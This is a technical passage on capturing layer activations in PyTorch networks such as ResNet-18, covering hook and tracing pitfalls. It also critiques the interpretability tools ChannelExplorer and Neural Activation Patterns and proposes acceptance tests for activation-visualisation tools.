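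To understand what a block computes, an analyst needs more than its output. The next table gives the metadata for all four recording points in the second block of stage 2. PyTorch calls this block "layer2.1" because it numbers blocks from zero.

| Recording point | Name in PyTorch | Stream | Resolution | Sign | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the branch | layer2.1.relu | none | 28×28 | zero or positive | mean |
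| Branch output | layer2.1.bn2 | added to stage 2 | 28×28 | any | mean |
| Sum before ReLU | layer2.1.add | stage 2 | 28×28 | any | mean |
| Sum after ReLU | layer2.1.relu_1 | stage 2 | 28×28 | zero or positive | mean |

Each row of this table describes 128 columns of activations. The adapter should get the resolution by running the network, because networks with the same name can differ. In the original ResNet-50, the first 1×1 convolution of stage 2 halves the height and width of the maps. In PyTorch's version, the 3×3 convolution that follows does this instead, so the first inner layer has 56×56 maps rather than 28×28.

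### Tokens, skip connections and repeated steps

A common vision transformer cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 patches and gives each one a vector of 768 numbers. The adapter can treat the patches as positions in a 14×14 map and the 768 coordinates as units. Twelve blocks then give 9,216 columns, which contain recordings of the same 768 stream coordinates at each block. Many of these models also have a class token, an extra vector that gathers information about the whole image. It needs its own columns because it has no position. The metadata should record that the axes of the stream are partly arbitrary, unlike those of the neurons inside the MLP modules.

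A U-Net first shrinks its feature maps and then enlarges them. Its skip connections join copies of earlier channels to later ones instead of adding them. If a layer joins 64 copied channels to 64 new ones, the array has 128 channels, but the table needs only 64 new columns. The adapter should record where each copied channel came from and include that channel only once, as with DenseNet. A search for exact duplicates would miss some copies, because some U-Nets crop the copied maps, which changes their means slightly.

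Image generators such as Stable Diffusion run a U-Net many times to produce one picture, so every unit has a separate activation at each step. If each row of the data represents one picture at one step, two channels that both weaken as the picture forms will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. Subtracting each channel's average at each step removes this effect, just as subtracting class averages removes shared responses to a class.

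### How recording goes wrong

PyTorch builds a network from modules, each of which is a layer or a group of layers. The usual way to record a module's activations is to attach a hook, a function that runs every time the module has computed its output (PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*). ResNet-18 causes three problems for hooks.

Each residual block applies the same ReLU module twice, once inside the branch and once after the addition. The network has nine ReLU modules but applies them 17 times. A hook that saves its result under the module's name overwrites the first output with the second. For this reason, Zmora's *Address the concern raised in issue #94* describes replacing the standard residual networks in the Distiller toolkit with versions that use each ReLU only once.

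The code adds the shortcut with the line `out += identity`, which is an ordinary operation rather than a module, so no hook runs. A hook on the ReLU that follows receives the ReLU's input as well as its output, but the ReLU has overwritten that input before the hook runs.

**Overwritten values.** To save memory, the addition and the ReLU in a residual block write their results over their inputs. In *Inconsistencies in getting intermediate layer outputs*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user tried to record a branch output in ResNet-50 in two ways, one of them with a hook, and got very different values. The hook was on the wrong module, but correcting this was not enough, because the hook stored only a reference to the output and the block later overwrote the values. The two methods agreed exactly once the hook stored a copy.

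Without the copy, the values recorded as the branch output are actually the sum after the ReLU. An analyst who records branch outputs to avoid inherited correlation would then include all of it. The same program can also be correct on one computer and wrong on another, because moving an array from a graphics card to main memory creates a copy. Pooling inside the hook is safe because it produces a new array.

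### Tracing the computation

The main alternative to hooks is to trace the network. PyTorch's *torch.fx* (2020) runs the code on placeholder values, records every operation and generates new code from the record. The record includes additions as well as modules. Repeated operations get separate names, such as "relu" and "relu_1", so the analyst can request any of the four recording points by name.

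Tracing does not entirely solve the problem of overwritten values. PyTorch's *create_feature_extractor* removes operations that the requested outputs don't need, but the remaining ReLU modules still overwrite their inputs. If an analyst requests all eight sums before the ReLU, the first seven will contain values from after the ReLU, because later blocks need those ReLUs' outputs. The eighth will be correct because the last ReLU is removed. Switching off the overwriting option in every ReLU module before tracing prevents this without changing the network's predictions.

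Requesting a shortened name such as "layer4" returns the last operation in that stage, which PyTorch warns may not be the output the user wants. The available operations can also differ between training and evaluation mode. Recordings should use evaluation mode, because in training mode batch normalisation makes one image's activations depend on the rest of its batch.

Tracing fails on some networks whose code contains loops or conditions that depend on the data. The forum thread *Extracting Features in vision models* reports such an error for Faster R-CNN, an object detector, and *Torch.fx for torch.nn.Transformer* reports one for PyTorch's general transformer module. Tracing may work on other transformers, depending on how the programmer wrote the code.

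| Situation | Hooks | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| One ReLU module used twice | The analyst has to count the calls | Each use has its own name |
| Sum before ReLU | The analyst has to add the branch output to the shortcut | Available by name |
| Overwritten values | Copy or pool inside the hook | Switch off overwriting in the ReLU modules |
| Loops or conditions that depend on the data | Work normally | Can stop with an error |

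An adapter can use tracing where it works and hooks elsewhere. PyTorch recommends checking that the traced and original networks give the same outputs within a small tolerance, and uses ResNet-18 as its example. This check wouldn't reveal that a recorded activation had been overwritten, because the outputs would still match.

### ChannelExplorer

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025, revised 2026) introduced an interactive tool for image networks. The tool draws the network as a diagram in which every layer opens to show several views. It is meant to show how well each layer separates classes. It supports convolutional networks, residual networks, Stable Diffusion and GANs, which train an image generator against a discriminator, a second network that tries to recognise generated images.

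By default, the tool reduces each feature map to one number by summing all values above an automatic threshold. It can also use the L2 norm, the mean or the maximum. All four methods use absolute values, usually from before the nonlinearity. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues found negative values in about 19% of InceptionV3's channels, but the tool's views looked much the same before and after the nonlinearity. Because absolute values discard the sign, two channels that are always exact negatives of each other have summaries that correlate at 1 instead of −1.

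There are three main views of a layer:

- The scatterplot shows each image as a point, placed by t-SNE unless the user chooses another method. Outlines mark clusters that the tool finds in the original summaries, which reduces the risk of trusting a misleading layout.
- The Jaccard view is a grid that compares every pair of images by their most active channels.
- The heatmap has one row per channel and one column per image. A channel that responds to a single class appears as a stripe across that class's images.

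The Jaccard view compares inputs rather than units, so it is not a co-activation matrix. For each image, the tool selects the fixed share of channels with the highest summaries, then calculates the Jaccard overlap between the sets selected for two images.

The same grid can result from different relations between channels. Suppose a layer has channels A, B, C and D, and the tool keeps the top two for each of three images. It selects AB, BC and AC in one network, and AD, BD and CD in another. Every pair of images has an overlap of 1/3 in both networks, but A and B are selected together on one image in the first network and never in the second. To measure co-activation, the analyst would have to list the images for which the tool selects each channel and compare those lists.

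Differences in scale between channels also affect the grid. If ten of a layer's 100 channels have large activations on every image and the tool keeps the top 10%, all images look identical. One example in the paper, 193 shared channels out of 1,364, doesn't fit the formula, because these two numbers must have an even sum when the selections are of equal size.

The heatmap is the only view that shows individual channels, and its default order is a questionable guide to which ones matter. The tool scores each channel by measuring the distance between the lists of summaries for each pair of classes and adding up these distances. Random variation also raises the score. With five classes of five images each, a channel whose summary is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest scores about 9, while a channel whose summaries are unrelated to class but have a standard deviation of 3 scores about 90. Dividing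 the differences between class averages by the variation within classes would correct this.

### What the four use cases establish

In the first use case, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues built a hierarchy of 50 ImageNet classes from the last convolutional stage of InceptionV3, with groups for fish, birds, other animals and man-made objects. In a smaller set of classes, bison resembled oxen, and ibex resembled bighorn sheep. The ox images split into muskoxen and bulls, and the bison images split by whether the surroundings were cold or hot. Retraining the final layer with both splits gave 1,002 classes without reducing accuracy. The bison split may reflect snow in the background more than the animal itself. The initial clusters also came from only 20 images per class.

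The same use case includes the discriminator of a GAN that enlarges images. Its last convolutional block responded similarly to coral reefs and cliffs, and to orangutans and Persian cats. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues suggest that the discriminator relies on textures such as stone and fur. This explanation is plausible, but they used only five images per class and did not change the textures to test it.

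The second use case is easier to verify. Among 50 images labelled "tiger cat", a separate cluster in the later layers contained photographs of tigers. The view only has to direct users to these photographs, because anyone can confirm the labelling error by looking at them.

The third involved removing channels from InceptionV3's last convolutional stage according to their order in the heatmap. The lowest-ranked channels often responded to borders and corners. Removing up to 74% of the channels lowered the mean average precision, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.500 to 0.498. The paper describes removing channels in descending order of importance, but presumably the least important were removed first.

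Two established pruning methods reached 0.501 after removing 40% of a layer's weights, but those tests used VGG16, so the similar scores are weak evidence about the methods. Removing random channels from the same layer might also do little damage, but no such comparison is reported.

For the fourth use case, Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues generated pictures from 100 descriptions of places and recorded activations in the middle of Stable Diffusion's U-Net at step 49 of 50. Natural and urban scenes formed separate groups. A picture generated from the prompt "A large open space during day" was plotted near the natural scenes. They interpret this as a default preference for nature, but one picture is too little evidence for that. They also note that neighbouring points sometimes had no meaningful similarity.

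### The user study and the tool's limits

The paper's abstract describes an evaluation with expert users. The participants were nine graduate students who had taken a deep learning course, four of whom were working with deep learning. One of the researchers facilitated one-hour sessions in which they examined 25 images from five classes in InceptionV3.

All nine participants chose white sharks and tiger sharks as the most easily confused classes, and African dogs as the least confused. Five chose Persian cats as the class that varied most internally, and four chose white sharks. All nine traced confusion to a similar range of layers. This shows that people can read the views consistently, but the study did not compare the tool with another or independently check whether the answers were right.

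In the last task, the students picked channels that seemed misleading, and removing all of them did not change performance. This only weakly supports their choices, because a network that tolerates losing 74% of a layer's channels would probably tolerate losing almost any small set of them.

ChannelExplorer works across layers that produce image-like maps, but not across all architectures. The 2025 version lists DenseNet as a supported network, but the revision does not. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues acknowledge that the tool is poorly suited to transformers and can show only one step of Stable Diffusion at a time. The use cases don't compare recording points within a residual block, so they don't test the tool on inherited correlation.

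Adding channel scores to the tool would also require more images. The tool can load up to 200 with 16 gigabytes of memory, and the heatmap becomes hard to read beyond about 50. If all 1,920 columns from ResNet-18 were independent, about 60,000 pairs would correlate above 0.3 or below −0.3 by chance over 50 images. Over 200 images, about 30 would. A tool should therefore calculate scores from thousands of images and use the small selection only for display.

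### Neural Activation Patterns

The framework in *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* also compares inputs, but uses every unit in a layer instead of only the most active ones. It reduces each feature map to its maximum, its minimum and maximum, its mean, or its mean and standard deviation. It then divides each unit's values by that unit's largest absolute value, so units with large activations don't dominate. Finally, it groups the images with HDBSCAN, which extends the DBSCAN algorithm that TopoAct uses.

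This scaling makes units more comparable but is sensitive to extreme values. If a unit's activations are 0, 1, 2 and 30, they become 0, 0.03, 0.07 and 1, so its ordinary responses have little effect on the clusters.

The choice of reduction changed the results. In an early layer of Inception V3, the maximum put images with artificial white backgrounds in the same group as images with bright areas. Using the mean and standard deviation together separated them best. Without any reduction, the method found few patterns.

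The framework extracted interpretable groups from ResNet50, ResNet50 V2, Inception V3 and two small convolutional networks. The first layer of a digit classifier separated ones by the direction they leaned. A late layer of ResNet50 V2 had a group of images of people holding fish. Nearly all the training images of tench showed the fish in someone's hands, so the network may have learned the setting instead of the fish. In an informal test, eight practitioners largely agreed on names for the groups.

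ResNet50 V2 produced more patterns than ResNet50. *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* suggests that the architecture or better learning might explain this. The recording point might also explain it, because only V2's pre-activation blocks can output negative values. A tool that stores only the layer's name would hide this difference.

The framework has a similar weakness with flatten layers, which rearrange a convolutional layer's maps into one long list without changing any numbers. The framework pools the maps but not the list, and the flatten layer didn't follow the usual trend of more patterns with more images. With labelled axes, the adapter would treat both layers alike.

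The paper states that the method could be applied to GANs, transformers and recurrent networks, but reports no tests on them. The claim is reasonable for the clustering step, which works on any table. However, the framework still needs an adapter that can distinguish tokens, positions and time steps. It also has no scores between units, and the paper leaves unit-level grouping to future work.

### ActiVis and Summit

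Two earlier tools summarise activations by class. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues describe ActiVis (Kahng et al., 2017) as a table of average activations for each class and write that it lacks detail on individual inputs, whereas *Neural Activation Patterns (NAPs)* describes a view of selected examples alongside their classes. A table of averages is easy to adapt to any layer that gives one number per unit. But class averages, like topographic activation maps, can't show whether two units share more than a preference for the same classes.

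Summit, by Hohman and colleagues (2019), identifies important units for a class and relates them across layers. It comes closer to mapping the network than the other tools do, but it is harder to generalise across architectures because following links between layers requires knowing which layers feed into which. In a residual network, linking only neighbouring layers leaves out many of the blocks that contribute to a residual stream channel.

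### Acceptance tests

Tests whose correct results are known in advance give stronger evidence that a visualisation tool works correctly than a list of supported architectures, which often means only that the program runs on them. The developer should repeat these tests for each architecture, because each needs its own adapter code.

| Test | Correct result | Likely cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
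| Add the recorded branch output to the recorded shortcut | The sum before ReLU, apart from rounding | Overwritten values or the wrong recording point |
| Rewrite a fully connected layer as a 1×1 convolution on 1×1 maps | The same table | Code that depends on the layer type |
| Flatten a convolutional layer's output | The same columns after pooling | Code that guesses positions from the array's shape |
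| Renumber the channels and the matching weights in the next layer | The same scores under the new numbers | Code that treats channel numbers as positions |
| Give a channel a constant output | No score and no edges | Code that replaces an undefined correlation with a number |

To test the tool, a developer can copy all of one channel's weights and batch normalisation values to another channel in the first convolution of a ResNet-18 block. The two channels then have the same activations on every image, so their correlation must be 1 with any reduction, and so must their Jaccard overlap if they are ever active. The same test works in a transformer's MLP if the developer copies one neuron's incoming weights to another neuron.

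ChannelExplorer's heatmap would show the planted pair as two identical rows, probably side by side because they have equal class distances. But unrelated channels with equal distances could also be neighbours, and the tool gives no pair score to distinguish the cases. The NAP framework's patterns are groups of images, so they would not reveal the pair.

Setting the scale and shift of a block's last batch normalisation to zero makes its residual branch output zero for every image. In the second block of stage 2, the input then passes through unchanged, because it is already non-negative and so the final ReLU has no effect. The block should therefore add no edges to the graph.

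A tool that simply correlates block outputs will fail this test. If the 128 channels have 200 edges after the first block, including the second block's output will add 728 edges: 200 that repeat the first block's, 400 between different channels across the two recordings, and 128 linking each channel to its own copy. A tool that scores branch outputs passes if it omits undefined correlations, while one that scores block outputs has to use the stream metadata to identify the inherited edges.

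The same situation can arise by accident in an untrained network. PyTorch has an option, off by default, that starts each block's last batch normalisation with a scale of zero. The shift also starts at zero, so with this option on, five of ResNet-18's eight blocks initially copy their inputs exactly. An analyst who uses an untrained network as a null model should check this setting before comparing edge counts.
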